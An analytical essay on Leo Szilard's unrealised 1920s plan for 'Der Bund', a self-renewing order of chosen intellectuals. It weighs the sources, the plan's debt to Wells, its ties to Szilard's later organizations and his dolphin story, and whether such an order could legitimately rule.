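# Leo Szilard's "Der Bund": a plan for an order of scientists and intellectuals to guide society

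## What Szilard proposed, and how we know

Der Bund was the physicist Leo Szilard's plan for an order of specially chosen and specially educated people who would guide public affairs and might eventually replace parliament. He worked it out in Berlin, in the mid-1920s by his own dating, but never managed to found the order. The German word means a league, bond or confederacy, and at other times Szilard wrote simply of "the Order". His own words about it are easiest to find in "Moonshine", the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which quotes a few sentences and paraphrases the rest.

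Szilard (1898–1964) grew up in Budapest, the son of a civil engineer. The Austro-Hungarian army drafted him in 1917, but a bad case of influenza kept him from the front. He left for Berlin at the end of 1919 to study engineering, could not bear the lectures, and switched to physics at the university. There he introduced himself to Albert Einstein and took a doctorate under Max von Laue in 1922. From 1925 he was a Privatdozent, a lecturer with the right to teach but no salary. He and Einstein also patented refrigerators. In the spring of 1933, with Hitler in office, he took the two suitcases he had ready and boarded a train to Vienna. He went on to London, where he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that September. He once told an audience that his two great interests in his youth were physics and politics.

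The Weimar Republic had come out of defeat, mutiny and riots, and in November 1923 a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Szilard recalled being convinced in the mid-1920s that parliamentary democracy would not last very long in Germany, though he thought it might survive "one or two generations". That helps to explain why his plan began with the young, since he thought he might have thirty or fifty years before parliament failed.

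### The plan, step by step

Szilard starts his argument by wishing for "a magical spell" for recognizing the "best" of the rising generation early in life. If we had one, he wrote, we could train them to think independently. The quotation marks around "best" are in the text. He wrote in the conditional, so he evidently knew that nobody had such a spell, but in the sentences Rhodes quotes he does not say what test or which judges would take its place.

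The pupils would next learn to think independently "in close association", so that they grew up attached to one another. Szilard expected this to produce "a spiritual leadership class with inner cohesion which would renew itself on its own". The word "spiritual" may mislead, since he may have had in mind the German *geistig*, which also covers the intellect. By "renew itself" he presumably meant that grown members would choose and teach the next pupils.

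These aims conflict a little, since people who have lived closely from an early age tend to agree. Szilard described the members' inner bond as "pervaded by a religious and scientific spirit", which may mean that he wanted the devotion of a religious order without a fixed doctrine. Members qualify through selection and upbringing, and nothing in the quoted text requires them to do research, so the phrase does not make the Bund an order of scientists.

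Members would take on exceptional responsibilities, "burdens" that might "demonstrate their devotion", and would get neither wealth nor personal glory. Rhodes quotes only fragments of Szilard's wording here, but the mechanism is familiar from monasteries. Demanding duties deter people who would join for personal gain and let members see who is serious.

In its mature form, the order would consist of cells of thirty to forty people. Rhodes writes that Szilard saw representative democracy working itself out "somehow" within them. The "somehow" is fair, because Szilard mentions decisions at a "top level" but Rhodes doesn't explain how a cell would connect to it.

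A worked example shows how large an order such cells could support. Both the arithmetic and the assumption that each cell sends one delegate upward are the author's, not Szilard's. If each cell has 35 members, the top cell holds 35 delegates, each from a different middle-level cell, so the middle level has 1,225 people. Each of them represents a base cell of 35, so the whole order has 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 members, roughly one German in 1,500 at the time. Cells of 30 would give 27,000 members, and cells of 40 would give 64,000. A fourth level of 35s would bring the total to just over 1.5 million, and still nobody would have to deliberate in a group of more than 35.

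Majority votes at each level do not by themselves make the result fair. A bare majority at the top is 18 delegates. If each of them won a middle cell by 18 votes to 17, and each of their 18 supporters had won a base cell by the same margin, the decision would rest on 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 members, a little under 14 per cent of the order. Szilard expected "fair majorities" at the top because of the way the order chose its members, and he claimed only "a good chance" of them.

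Szilard left open how the order would exercise power. He thought such a group could influence public affairs even without a formal structure or a place in the constitution. It might also become part of the political system, working alongside government and parliament, or "in the place of government and parliament". At another time he wrote that the order was not meant to resemble a political party and was "supposed to represent the state". Since a party competes for office and can lose, the comparison suggests that he had something more permanent in mind, even if he had not decided how it would come about.

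### Whose words these are

Rhodes quotes Szilard in English, in abridged extracts joined by his own paraphrase. He draws on at least two texts: the proposal and a passage about representing the state. Szilard wrote the second "at a different time", and its past tense ("was not supposed to be") reads as if he were explaining an old idea to someone who had misunderstood it. So the most sweeping sentence about the Bund may well be a later explanation of it.

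*Leo Szilard Papers* (2005), UC San Diego's guide to his archive, lists an undated folder of edited typescript drafts titled "Bund". According to the guide, most of the writings in that series date from 1946 or later, and little of the collection predates his move to America. The catalogue entry doesn't show whether the drafts are Berlin papers or a later retyping or translation of them.

The archivists recommend further reading on Szilard's life, including *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, edited by Spencer Weart and Gertrud Weiss Szilard (1978), and William Lanouette's biography, *Genius in the Shadows*. Both are good places to look for a fuller text of the plan. The quotations above come from Rhodes rather than directly from the 1978 volume, and none of the details depend on Lanouette.

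A more colourful version of the plan circulates online. In Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the entrepreneur Zachary Lerangis writes that recruits would be chosen as promising teenagers and that members would keep only the minimum they needed to live on. He adds that many would take vows of celibacy and that members would acquire key positions in society's main institutions. The essay has no source notes.

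| Element of the plan | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Early choice of the "best", education in close association, a class that renews itself | Szilard, as Rhodes quotes him |
| "Burdens" in place of wealth and glory | Single words of Szilard's inside a paraphrase by Rhodes |
| Rule beside government and parliament, or instead of them | Szilard, as Rhodes quotes him |
| An order that represents the state; "fair majorities" at the top | Szilard, as Rhodes quotes him, the first of these from a different time |
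| Cells of thirty to forty | Paraphrase by Rhodes; Palladium has "a few dozen" |
| Teenage recruits, celibacy, minimum income, key positions | Palladium only |

Some of the details Lerangis adds are close to the text Rhodes quotes. "At an early age" could easily mean the teens, and a member who gives up wealth might live on a minimum. Celibacy is harder to infer, because no line Rhodes quotes mentions it. It would suit an order with a "religious" spirit whose members seek out burdens, and Lerangis may have found it in the 1978 volume or in Lanouette. Rhodes also doesn't report a plan to place members in key institutions, which is a more definite political strategy than influence without formal office.

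Rhodes and Lerangis may not be independent sources. Both quote the sentence about representing the state and cut it at exactly the same point. Lerangis may have taken it from Rhodes, or both may have used the same printed text. Either way, their agreement on that sentence adds little evidence. The claims about celibacy and the minimum income should remain attributed to Lerangis until someone matches them to the drafts. This may not be hard, since UC San Diego Library has put most of the collection online as the *Leo Szilard Papers*, some 1,842 items.

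### The date, and the debt to Wells

People often connect the Bund with the English novelist H. G. Wells, whose tract *The Open Conspiracy* Szilard read in 1928. The tract called on science-minded industrialists and financiers to work together publicly for a world republic. Szilard borrowed the title phrase and used it on and off for the rest of his life. In 1929 he travelled to London to meet Wells and bid for the Central European rights to his books. A year later Szilard was trying to gather a group of his own.

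But Szilard dated his idea to "the mid-twenties in Germany". If he was right, he had the plan two or three years before he read Wells's tract, so it cannot have come from there. Rhodes concludes that, in that case, Szilard would have gone to London partly because he admired the insight of a famous man who had reached a similar conclusion.

The date rests on Szilard's memory, which is sometimes wrong about dates. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript of interviews taped late in his life, Szilard (1968) gave 1930 as the year when Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the German central bank, startled him by refusing, at a meeting in Paris, to pay reparations unless Germany got its colonies back. This seems to have been the meeting of the Young committee on reparations, which sat in Paris in the first half of 1929. In the same pages, Szilard says that he left Germany a few days after the Reichstag fire of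 27 February 1933, but then says that he took the train close to the first of April.

The historian Bernard Bailyn, one of Szilard's editors, read the material for an enlarged edition of the reminiscences. In a June 1969 letter to Szilard's widow, he called the passages on childhood and adolescence "fairly thin in substance". He was also uneasy about their tone and much preferred the documents.

Still, these errors are of weeks or about a year. For Wells's tract to have come first, Szilard would have to be wrong by two years or more about something he regarded as his own invention. That is possible, and he may have had a motive to claim priority, but it is not the most likely reading. Szilard could also have had the idea in 1925 and written or rewritten the drafts after 1928 with Wells in mind.

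The differences between the two schemes also count against the idea that Szilard simply borrowed from Wells. Wells wanted people who already had money and influence to act openly, whereas Szilard wanted to find young people and bring them up together in a tight group that would then reproduce itself. Wells wanted a world republic, while the Bund text refers to government and parliament, which in Berlin meant one particular, shaky parliament.

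An earlier book by Wells, *A Modern Utopia* (1905), is much closer. It describes a voluntary ruling order, the "samurai", who live under a strict rule of conduct and run the world state. Szilard might have known it, since UC San Diego's archivists write that he read Wells avidly as a young man and took many ideas from him. But the book they name is *The World Set Free*, a novel featuring atomic bombs. They say he read it in 1932, which was too late for it to shape the Bund. Rhodes's chapter does not mention *A Modern Utopia*, so the idea that the samurai influenced Szilard's plan remains a conjecture, though one worth checking.

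Szilard traced his values to his childhood. He credited his mother's children's tales with his "predilection for 'Saving the World'", and named *The Tragedy of Man*, a Hungarian classic that he read at ten, as the next most serious influence. The Hungarian-American newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1979) printed the passage after his death. He also had a habit of starting organizations. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he started a student association in Budapest as early as 1919, during the brief Soviet republic there.

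Szilard also had a working model in the physics community around him. Rhodes describes the physics of the period as almost an international guild, in which students sought out masters and learned by working near them. Szilard arrived in Berlin as an unknown engineering student and soon gained Einstein's attention through the strength of his ideas. The idea of "education in close association" probably owes something to that experience. We can safely credit *The Open Conspiracy* with no more than a name that Szilard liked, some encouragement to act, and perhaps a share in the wording of the drafts.

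### The attempt of 1930

Very little is on record about Szilard's one attempt to start the Bund. Rhodes writes that in 1930 a burst of optimism, "or opportunism", moved him to organize a group of acquaintances, most of them young physicists, as a first step toward banding together. Rhodes does not name them or say how many there were, where they met, what Szilard asked of them or why nothing came of it.

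The timing partly explains this. By his own account, this was when Szilard concluded that something would go wrong in Germany and moved all his money to Switzerland. If the Paris meeting that alarmed him took place in 1929, the alarm came before the recruiting and may have prompted it. He no longer had the generation or two that the plan assumed. The acquaintances he turned to were adults already trained by other people, so the early selection and shared schooling had dropped out. In 1930 he was assembling at most a founding circle for the Bund. Most of these acquaintances were physicists, but this need not reflect any rule of the order, since physicists were the people he knew.

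Szilard's later remarks about those years suggest what he thought was missing. He recalled that the Germans around him always asked what good opposing something would do, and decided that they would only lose their influence. He said he concluded in 1931 that Hitler would come to power because there would be no resistance. People who had accepted burdens as proof of devotion might have behaved differently. This link to the Bund is an inference, and Szilard was speaking some thirty years later. His passage on 1930 discusses Schacht and the bank transfer but does not mention the physicists.

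Another late text is harder to reconcile with the Bund. In a 1960 draft for a memoir, filed under *Berlin, 1920-1933*, Szilard wrote that from the age of thirteen he had kept physics and public affairs "sealed in water-tight compartments" and that it never occurred to him the two would meet. Yet by 1930 he was recruiting physicists for a political order with a "scientific spirit". Perhaps he meant only that he never expected the content of physics, the nuclei and neutrons, to become a public matter, as it did for him after 1933. Or he may have been mixing the two for years as a young man and simplified the story in his memoir draft.

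Einstein, who shared patents with Szilard in this period, would be the most interesting witness to the plan. He may have written a letter recommending Szilard to the British journalist H. N. Brailsford, which could bear on the 1930 attempt, but neither the letter nor any connection to the Bund is confirmed. Lerangis lists Einstein among the peers who held "similar views" to Szilard's, but cites no source, and the remark concerns the wartime struggle over who should control nuclear technology. Rhodes reports that Einstein first said "That's impossible" about Szilard's thesis, then said he liked it very much after five or ten minutes of explanation. Rhodes does not report any opinion Einstein had of the Bund.

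## Was the Bund the root of Szilard's later organizing?

Richard Rhodes writes in *Moonshine* that Szilard pursued "one version or another" of the Bund throughout his life, and that after 1933 he led a drive to assemble "a Bund of sorts" that would influence the world even more than Nazism did. Rhodes seems to mean the refugee physicists who pressed for the atomic bomb, whom he calls a "closely knit group of people," a phrase from Szilard's plan. Zachary Lerangis claims more broadly that the Bund permeated all of Szilard's efforts. On this view, the organizations Szilard was later involved in were versions of the order he failed to found in Berlin.

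There are good reasons to think the Bund was the root of Szilard's later organizing. He kept using Wells's phrase "open conspiracy", gathering circles of people he knew, and trying to steer governments from outside. In his postwar lectures, according to the archivists at UC San Diego, he advocated "an elite leadership role for the international scientific community". The plan allowed for influence without any formal structure, so a loose network could count as an early stage of a Bund. After losing the country he wanted to save, Szilard may well have kept the plan's aim and dropped the schooling it called for.

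This argument is hard to refute, which is a weakness. If a Bund needs no structure, selection or schooling, almost any group of clever friends with a cause is one. Rhodes also doesn't quote Szilard calling any later group a Bund.

William Lanouette, Szilard's biographer, is more reserved about the connection. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), he describes the Bund as an idea for saving the Weimar Republic. Szilard would educate the best and brightest of several countries, who would inform one another and then go on "in some unexplained way" to advise governments. Lanouette does not present Szilard's later organizations as versions of the Bund. In his article on Szilard's politics, which The Nuclear World carries, he describes Szilard's institutions from 1919 to 1962 and remarks that Szilard "loved to create new institutions", but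 he does not mention the Bund. He instead traces the "narrow margin of hope" that Szilard took from *The Tragedy of Man* as a boy, which is a continuity of character that doesn't depend on the plan.

Lanouette's Bund is also milder than the one in Rhodes's quotations, since it advises governments and never replaces them. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because some of Szilard's later groups look like a Bund of advisers, but none looks like an order that represents the state.

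The rival reading is that each later body responded to a particular emergency and took in whoever could help. None selected young people, imposed a common discipline or claimed to govern. To choose between the readings, we need to know who selected each body's members, what bound them and what power they sought.

### Rescue and secrecy, 1933–1939

The Academic Assistance Council began in Vienna in the spring of 1933, largely by luck. Szilard recalled running into the economist Jacob Marschak in the street and suggesting that they help the scholars who would have to leave Germany. Marschak knew a wealthy economist named Schlesinger, who took them to a colleague, who mentioned that William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, was in town. Beveridge was staying at Szilard's hotel. Over tea he agreed to form a committee in England, and he asked Szilard to come to London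 and keep prodding him. By the time Szilard phoned from London, Beveridge had become free and could start at once.

So Szilard instigated the council, and the archivists' wording, that he "influenced" Beveridge to found it, seems about right. The Nazi dismissals determined whom it would help, and it sought only the power to find them posts. The English policy of mainly helping younger people, without requiring an established name, might support the continuity view, but Szilard does not claim it as his idea. Once the work was "more or less organized", he left it to others and thought about going into biology. The founder of a lifelong order would probably not have left so soon. The council continued without him, and The New York Review of Books credits it, under a later name, with helping thousands of persecuted academics.

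The attempt to keep fission results secret in 1939 is much closer to the Bund, and Wells may have supplied a model. Szilard had by then read Wells's *The World Set Free*. In a passage that Rhodes quotes, the novel's scientist hero thinks that "some secret association of wise men" should look after his discovery until the world is readier for it.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released further neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might follow, and he wanted to keep that possibility from the Germans. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter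 privately and publish nothing if the neutrons appeared. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them at Columbia University on 3 March, in an experiment that took one afternoon.

Both Columbia teams, Szilard's and Fermi's, sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked it to delay printing them. At a meeting in Washington, Szilard and Edward Teller opposed publication. Fermi favoured it but agreed to abide by the majority. They were still in Washington when they heard that Joliot-Curie's group had sent a paper on the same discovery to *Nature*. Fermi now wanted to publish everything. Szilard argued that silence could still work, because the Americans would know the French results while the French would not know theirs, and this disadvantage would persuade Joliot-Curie to stop publishing too.

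They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who chose to publish after a few weeks. According to Szilard, the decision was based on a mistake. Isidor Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew about the work and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet.

For a few weeks, a handful of friends tried to control a discovery on which the coming war might depend, and they put the question to a vote. But Szilard could not choose whose silence he needed, because anyone with uranium and a suitable neutron source could do the experiment. Unlike an order, which can act on a majority, a pact of silence fails as soon as one laboratory publishes. Perhaps people brought up together would have kept silent, and a believer in the Bund could take the failure as proof that it was needed.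 Szilard instead let a dean settle the argument.

### Campaigning in Washington, 1945–1946

In the autumn of 1945, scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge formed the associations that became the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the Chicago scientists started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Lanouette doesn't name Szilard as a founder of either, but he credits him with a leading part in the campaign against the May-Johnson bill, which would have left atomic energy in the Army's hands. Szilard rallied the chemist Harold Urey and others to testify against it. After the bill was defeated, he helped negotiate the plan for a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The scientists opposed Army control partly because they thought no other power would believe American offers of arms control while soldiers ran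 the programme.

This case fits the rival reading best. The Manhattan Project had already selected these people by hiring them, and a bill in Congress set their timetable. They wanted elected politicians to hand control to other civilians, and did not ask to govern. Szilard spent months persuading Congress, although in Berlin he had imagined doing without a parliament.

In 1946 Szilard joined Einstein, Urey and Hans Bethe in the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. It was a far more select group, but its purpose was to educate the public. By 1950 he was joking to Niels Bohr, in a letter that Lanouette quotes, that the world seemed "beyond saving", which left him more time for biology.

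### Two institutes and a conference

Of Szilard's later plans, the one most like the Bund on paper was for biology. In January 1957 Szilard and the chemist William Doering sent the publisher Cass Canfield a proposal for two linked institutes. Their *Memorandum* gave one institute six to eight permanent staff, free to work on any biological question they liked. The other, the Institute for Problem Studies, would have no permanent scientists. Researchers would move onto its payroll for as long as a practical project held their interest. Birth control might take two thirds of its attention in the first five years, and other examples included smoking and heart disease.

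Nine to twelve "affiliate members", distinguished scientists who came for at least a week a year, would outnumber the permanent staff. Together the two groups, fifteen to twenty people in all, would decide on the projects and control new appointments, so they would choose their own successors, much as the Bund was to "renew itself on its own". Doering and Szilard preferred to recruit the first staff as a group, picking men with overlapping interests who were likely to get on. The problem institute could also take up questions of "political thought" with a two-thirds vote of both the affiliates and the trustees.

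By this time, though, Szilard saw closeness as a danger. Junior researchers could join the permanent staff only if three quarters of the affiliates agreed, a rule whose stated purpose was to avoid "inbreeding". The Bund would have encouraged inbreeding by educating its pupils together from an early age. Its members were also to show their devotion by taking on burdens, whereas Doering and Szilard wanted people who did research for pleasure, and doubted that those driven by "duty" would be the most imaginative. They also ruled out propaganda and attempts to influence legislation. The proposal contributed to the Salk Institute in California. Lanouette says that Szilard helped Jonas Salk establish it, while the archivists say only that Szilard's ideas influenced the planning.

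The Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, also began in 1957. Accounts of Szilard's role in them differ. According to the archivists at UC San Diego, his ideas inspired Einstein and Bertrand Russell to organize the conferences, but Einstein died in April 1955, two years before the first meeting. Lanouette says in the interview that Szilard helped set them up, and in his article that Szilard "joined" the first one.

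Szilard's clearest contribution came at a planning meeting in London that December. Russell wanted to turn Pugwash into a public movement. Szilard, who was only sitting in, objected that its whole value was in being off the record, and he won over enough of the others. Lanouette heard this from Joseph Rotblat, who later led the conferences.

If the Bund was what Lanouette describes, a group of able people from several countries who would inform one another and then advise governments, Pugwash resembled it fairly closely. Pugwash was small and discreet, and it held no office. But its participants were adults with their own careers and countries, and they owed one another no obedience. Pugwash depended on this independence because each participant had to be believed at home, which would have been harder for members of an order with strong "inner cohesion."

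### Officials and senators, 1961–1962

In 1962 Szilard tried and failed to arrange informal meetings between lower-ranking American and Soviet officials, a plan he called the "Angels Project". The archivists describe it in one sentence, which doesn't explain how he meant to choose the officials. But people already working for two rival governments would be odd recruits for an order meant to stand beside government or replace it.

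The Council for a Livable World grew partly out of another failure, a petition condemning the Bay of Pigs invasion. Szilard asked his fellow members of the National Academy of Sciences to sign it in April 1961, soon after his election to the academy, and only one in six did. His old friend James Franck wrote to him that scientists tend to mistake their scientific reputation for political expertise. Lanouette writes in The Nuclear World that this persuaded Szilard to give up petitions and look for a way to become an insider. In November he began a lecture tour of eight campuses, and in 1962 he founded the council, which was first called the Council to Abolish War. The American Institute of Physics lists him as co-chair of the council's board until 1964, the year he died.

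The council picked Senate candidates who favoured arms control and asked its members to write them cheques, which it delivered in bundles. It encouraged members to give 2 per cent of their income. Because every state has two senators, donations had the most influence in states with few people. Lanouette puts the cost of influencing George McGovern's successful campaign in South Dakota at about $60,000. If members earned a hypothetical $10,000 a year, 300 of them giving 2 per cent could raise that in a year. The Council for a Livable World quotes Szilard as reasoning that neither the "sweet voice of reason" nor campaign contributions would be enough, but that the two combined "might very well do the job".

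Lanouette calls the council Szilard's "first and only popular and democratic political effort". He thereby concedes quite a lot to the continuity view, because the phrase implies that Szilard's earlier efforts were neither popular nor democratic. It also slightly overstates how democratic the council was, since the organizers chose the candidates while the members paid. The members' 2 per cent contributions look like a mild form of the Bund's "burdens". But the council's strategy assumed that the Senate would decide on treaties, and voters could reject every candidate the council backed.

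### The dolphins

Szilard's fiction takes the idea of the Bund further than any organization he started. In 1960, during a year in hospital, he dictated the first draft of a "history" of the next twenty-five years, using a tape recorder he had for an oral history project. In the title story of *The Voice of the Dolphins and Other Stories*, Szilard (1961) imagines an American-Soviet biology institute in Vienna. Its staff announce that they have learned to talk to dolphins, and that dolphins are far more intelligent than people.

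The staff publish a series of major discoveries in molecular biology under the dolphins' names, and five Nobel Prizes follow. The prizes have to go to the institute, but the dolphins get the credit, and their prestige becomes "almost fabulous". The institute then patents an edible alga that also lowers women's fertility, and the royalties soon exceed its government subsidies. It buys television stations and broadcasts a political programme that sets out the possible solutions to each problem and what each would require. The dolphins then start making their own proposals, including one for UN commissions to advise governments across South America. Most people think it unrealistic, but the General Assembly passes it with a two-thirds majority because of the dolphins' standing.

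Szilard's remarks about politics suggest why the scientists need dolphins. He complains about the Washington slogan that scientists should be "on tap but not on top". He also observes that when a scientist speaks, colleagues ask only whether it is true, while a politician's colleagues first ask, "Why does he say it?" A scientist who enters politics will face the politician's question. A dolphin has no party, country or career, so listeners can judge its proposals on their merits. The story doesn't state this reason, but its ending is consistent with it. Sheffield recounts in *When Speaking as a Scientist is Not Enough* that the dolphins lead the world almost to total disarmament and then die of a virus. The institute burns down, and inquiries lead many to suspect that the scientists had been doing the talking all along.

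Rhodes takes the institute in Szilard's story to be the Bund "suitably disguised", and he has a point, because a small, select group guides the world without any constitutional position. The group is also not open about its methods. The broadcasters say their task is "to clarify rather than to persuade", but in the text reproduced as PIR Center's *The Voice of the Dolphins* (2022), the institute also runs "special agencies" in South American capitals, each of which spends up to $15 million a year bribing members of the government to act in the public interest.

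Sheffield reads the story more gently, seeing both the Bund and the dolphins as attempts to protect rational discussion from dogma. He describes Szilard's scientists as "merely a voice of reason", but the bribes make that hard to accept. He is answering the critic John Canaday, who finds the dolphins' voice elitist and insular and points out that the institute has no humanists. Szilard later brings in some political scientists, so the institute is not completely closed, but by then the biologists have already built up its authority.

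The story is a satire, and Szilard said it was about "the stupidity of man". *Listening to the Dolphins*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, nevertheless treats it as serious political thought, and the council gives some reason to agree. In the story, scientists pay politicians to do the right thing. Szilard founded the council two years after dictating it, and the council did something similar legally.

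Even so, much of the Bund is missing from the story. The institute's staff are already trained scientists when they apply, nearly all applicants get in, and no new generation takes over from them.

### A code for one person

Szilard also wrote "Ten Commandments" (*Zehn Gebote*), rules for living addressed throughout to an individual as "Du", the familiar singular "you" in German. Lanouette connects them with August 1939, just after the letter to Roosevelt, but some copies of the German text are dated 30 October 1940. Several of the rules, such as eating only when hungry and being ready to leave whenever the call comes, would suit a member of a religious order.

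Other commandments would make life in an order difficult. Szilard tells the reader to aim at a worthy goal without asking whether his deeds will reach it, because deeds should be examples and not means to an end. The reader should speak to others as he does to himself, whatever effect his words may have. The scientists in Vienna do the opposite. After six years of work, he should spend the seventh alone or among strangers, so that his friends' memory of him does not stop him from being what he has become. Someone raised in "close association" with fellow members would find that rule very hard to follow. The commandments mention no superiors, meetings or penalties.

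### What came back and what did not

| Body | Szilard's part | Who chose the members | What bound them | What they sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Assistance Council, 1933 | Instigator | Beveridge formed the committee | A rescue task | Posts for refugees |
| Withholding of fission results, 1939 | Leader | Nobody; the experiment was open to any able laboratory | Friendship and promises | Control of dangerous knowledge |
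| May-Johnson campaign, 1945–46 | Leading organizer | The wartime project, by hiring them | Shared alarm | Civilian control, through Congress |
| Doering-Szilard institutes, 1957 | Co-author of the plan | Existing members | Pleasure in research | Practical results for public agencies |
| Pugwash, 1957 | Early participant who helped keep it private | The organizers | Confidential talk | Advice to governments |
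| Angels Project, 1962 | Would-be organizer | Unclear | Unclear | Contact between officials |
| Council for a Livable World, 1962 | Founder and co-chair | Donors chose to join | Money for a cause | Votes in the Senate |

The Bund idea that recurs most often is a small circle of able people who hold no office and try to guide those who do. Szilard also kept his belief that such people reason better than politicians. None of the seven bodies, nor the dolphin story, includes the early selection, the shared upbringing, the cells or the idea of replacing parliament.

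Even the features that recur need not come from the Bund. Szilard and his brother Béla ran a student association in 1919, years before the plan. It handed out leaflets and tried to organize discussions. Lanouette says its purpose was to help clarify political and economic issues, much like that of the dolphins' television programme. Szilard also brought people together to discuss subjects outside politics. In postwar Chicago he gathered biologists, several of them future Nobel laureates, for a monthly dinner called the "Molecular Biology Marching and Chowder Society", so that they could trade ideas without waiting for the journals.

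The Bund and the later organizations probably all came from a habit that Szilard had before he drew up the plan. The Bund was the most ambitious and least practical result of that habit. Rhodes's phrase "one version or another" is fair if it refers to the habit. To show that the Bund was the root of the rest, we would need evidence such as a letter in which Szilard himself made the connection.

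## Could such an order have held power, and should it?

Szilard's plan for the Bund may have been unjust, unworkable or both, whatever it contributed to his later organizations. These are separate questions, because a group of experts can gain influence without having any right to it. Szilard left an argument about the right to rule. The best evidence on whether the Bund could have gained influence is what happened when he and his colleagues tried to advise the US government between 1939 and 1945.

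### The case for rule by the order

Szilard makes his clearest argument that better discussion could settle political questions in *The Voice of the Dolphins*. In a booklet, the story's fictional institute says that political issues are often complex but rarely as "deep" as the scientific problems solved since 1900. It says scientists solved those problems quickly because they discussed them constantly, and that the same kind of discussion should speed up politics. It also says that scientists rarely think they have the whole truth, while a politician thinks he has it and only needs to persuade people.

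Zachary Lerangis, writing in Palladium, quotes this as Szilard's own belief and does not mention that it comes from a story. Szilard probably did believe it, but the story's narrator goes on to say that the dolphins' programme "did not provide political leadership" and only made it possible for leadership to arise. As written, the argument supports a good forum for debate, not an order that replaces parliament.

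Szilard needs to show that the people who discuss best should also decide. The Bund's selection of members and the sacrifices it asks of them are part of that case. A member who can gain neither wealth nor glory has less reason to distort the truth, so others could judge the proposal and ignore the motive. The story also includes a joke about majority rule, asking whether a democracy must hold that "two morons are better than one genius". The historian Barton J. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, takes the joke as a sign of real elitism and writes that Szilard believed in authority, hierarchy and the wisdom of the intelligentsia.

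Sacrifice removes money and fame as motives, but not the desire to be right or to be in charge. Szilard's fictional scientists bribe governments even though they want nothing for themselves.

### Objections and available replies

Most people would live under the order without belonging to it, and they could neither choose its members nor remove them. Members would vote in their cells, but that makes the leaders answerable only to other members. The version in which the order merely advises and parliament can ignore it avoids this problem, but it gives up the claim to rule. In the passages Rhodes quotes, Szilard does not answer the objection for an order "in the place of government and parliament". Bernstein reports that Szilard distrusted participatory democracy and took offence at the sit-ins by black Southerners. An order that picks its own members would need a way to hear from people the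 authorities had shut out, and the plan does not provide one.

Szilard came closer to a democratic justification in July 1945, in a letter asking colleagues to circulate a petition against using the atomic bomb. The public did not know the bomb existed. Szilard argued that the scientists who had worked on it were a cross-section of the public, and the only members of it able to take a view. This argument gives experts a mandate to speak for people whom secrecy keeps ignorant. Unlike the Bund's mandate, which had no end date, this one lapses once the public knows the facts, and Szilard tried to publish the petition soon after Hiroshima.

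It is also unclear who would pick the "best" before the order existed. Szilard acknowledged this difficulty with his phrase "magical spell", but he does not seem to have had an answer to it. Nobody can check a teenager's political judgement for decades. Szilard might have cited physics, where established men had quickly recognized an unknown student, but they could check his thesis. If the founders chose badly, their pupils would choose the next generation, and the mistake would persist.

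Scientific skill may not carry over to politics. Einstein said in 1930, the year Szilard was recruiting for the Bund, that Szilard "tends to overestimate the role of rational thought in human life". Bernstein gives later examples. Szilard privately proposed that Eisenhower and Stevenson, the rival candidates of 1952, run together in 1956. In 1960 he advised John F. Kennedy to give $10,000 to the campaign of his opponent Hubert Humphrey, which had run out of money, and to let the story leak.

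Szilard could answer that the Bund would educate its members for public affairs from the start, and that working scientists sometimes judged better than the people in charge. After the war, he and the younger physicists expected Russia to have an atomic bomb within five years, while Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Arthur Compton, who had run the wartime research, expected it to take perhaps fifteen. President Truman announced the first Soviet test in September 1949. But Bush, Conant and Compton had also had careers in science or engineering. Szilard explained their error by saying that an expert believes he is "in possession of the truth" and makes no allowance for surprises, which is almost exactly the complaint about politicians in the booklet.

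The last objection is that pupils who grow up together may learn to think alike. Lerangis writes that the Bund's emphasis on independent thought would lead it to discard ruling opinion regularly, but that emphasis is an aim without a method for achieving it. Szilard could reply that physicists share a training and still argue constantly. His experience with the 1945 petition is less encouraging. By his account, all the leading physicists at the Chicago laboratory signed the first version, as did many of the leading biologists, but hardly any chemists did. The chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb or continuing the war would take more lives. Szilard thought killing a city's inhabitants raised another issue.

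The split by department suggests that close colleagues influence one another's politics. It also weakens the claim that political problems are shallow. The scientists in both groups knew about the bomb and could discuss it with each other. More discussion might not have led them to agree, because they disagreed about what mattered.

Szilard's arguments make a reasonable case for giving a group of experts a hearing, which is what he asked for in Washington, but not for letting the group govern.

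### The Einstein letter and the Briggs committee

In July 1939, Szilard's calculations convinced him that uranium and graphite might sustain a chain reaction. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would get hold of the uranium in the Belgian Congo, so they went to see Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. An acquaintance then sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist who offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted a short and a long version, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August. Szilard heard in October that Sachs had delivered it.

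In a covering letter to Sachs, Szilard hoped for "a man, having courage and imagination" who could act on the matter "with some measure of authority". Lerangis reads the proposal for a liaison between the scientists and the government as a step towards the Bund, and thinks Szilard was implicitly recommending himself. A single go-between would be a very small step towards such an order. Szilard credited the idea of a liaison to Einstein, though this may have been tact, since he had drafted Einstein's letter. When Sachs asked in October whom to invite to a meeting, Szilard suggested Edward Teller as the go-between because Teller lived in Washington.

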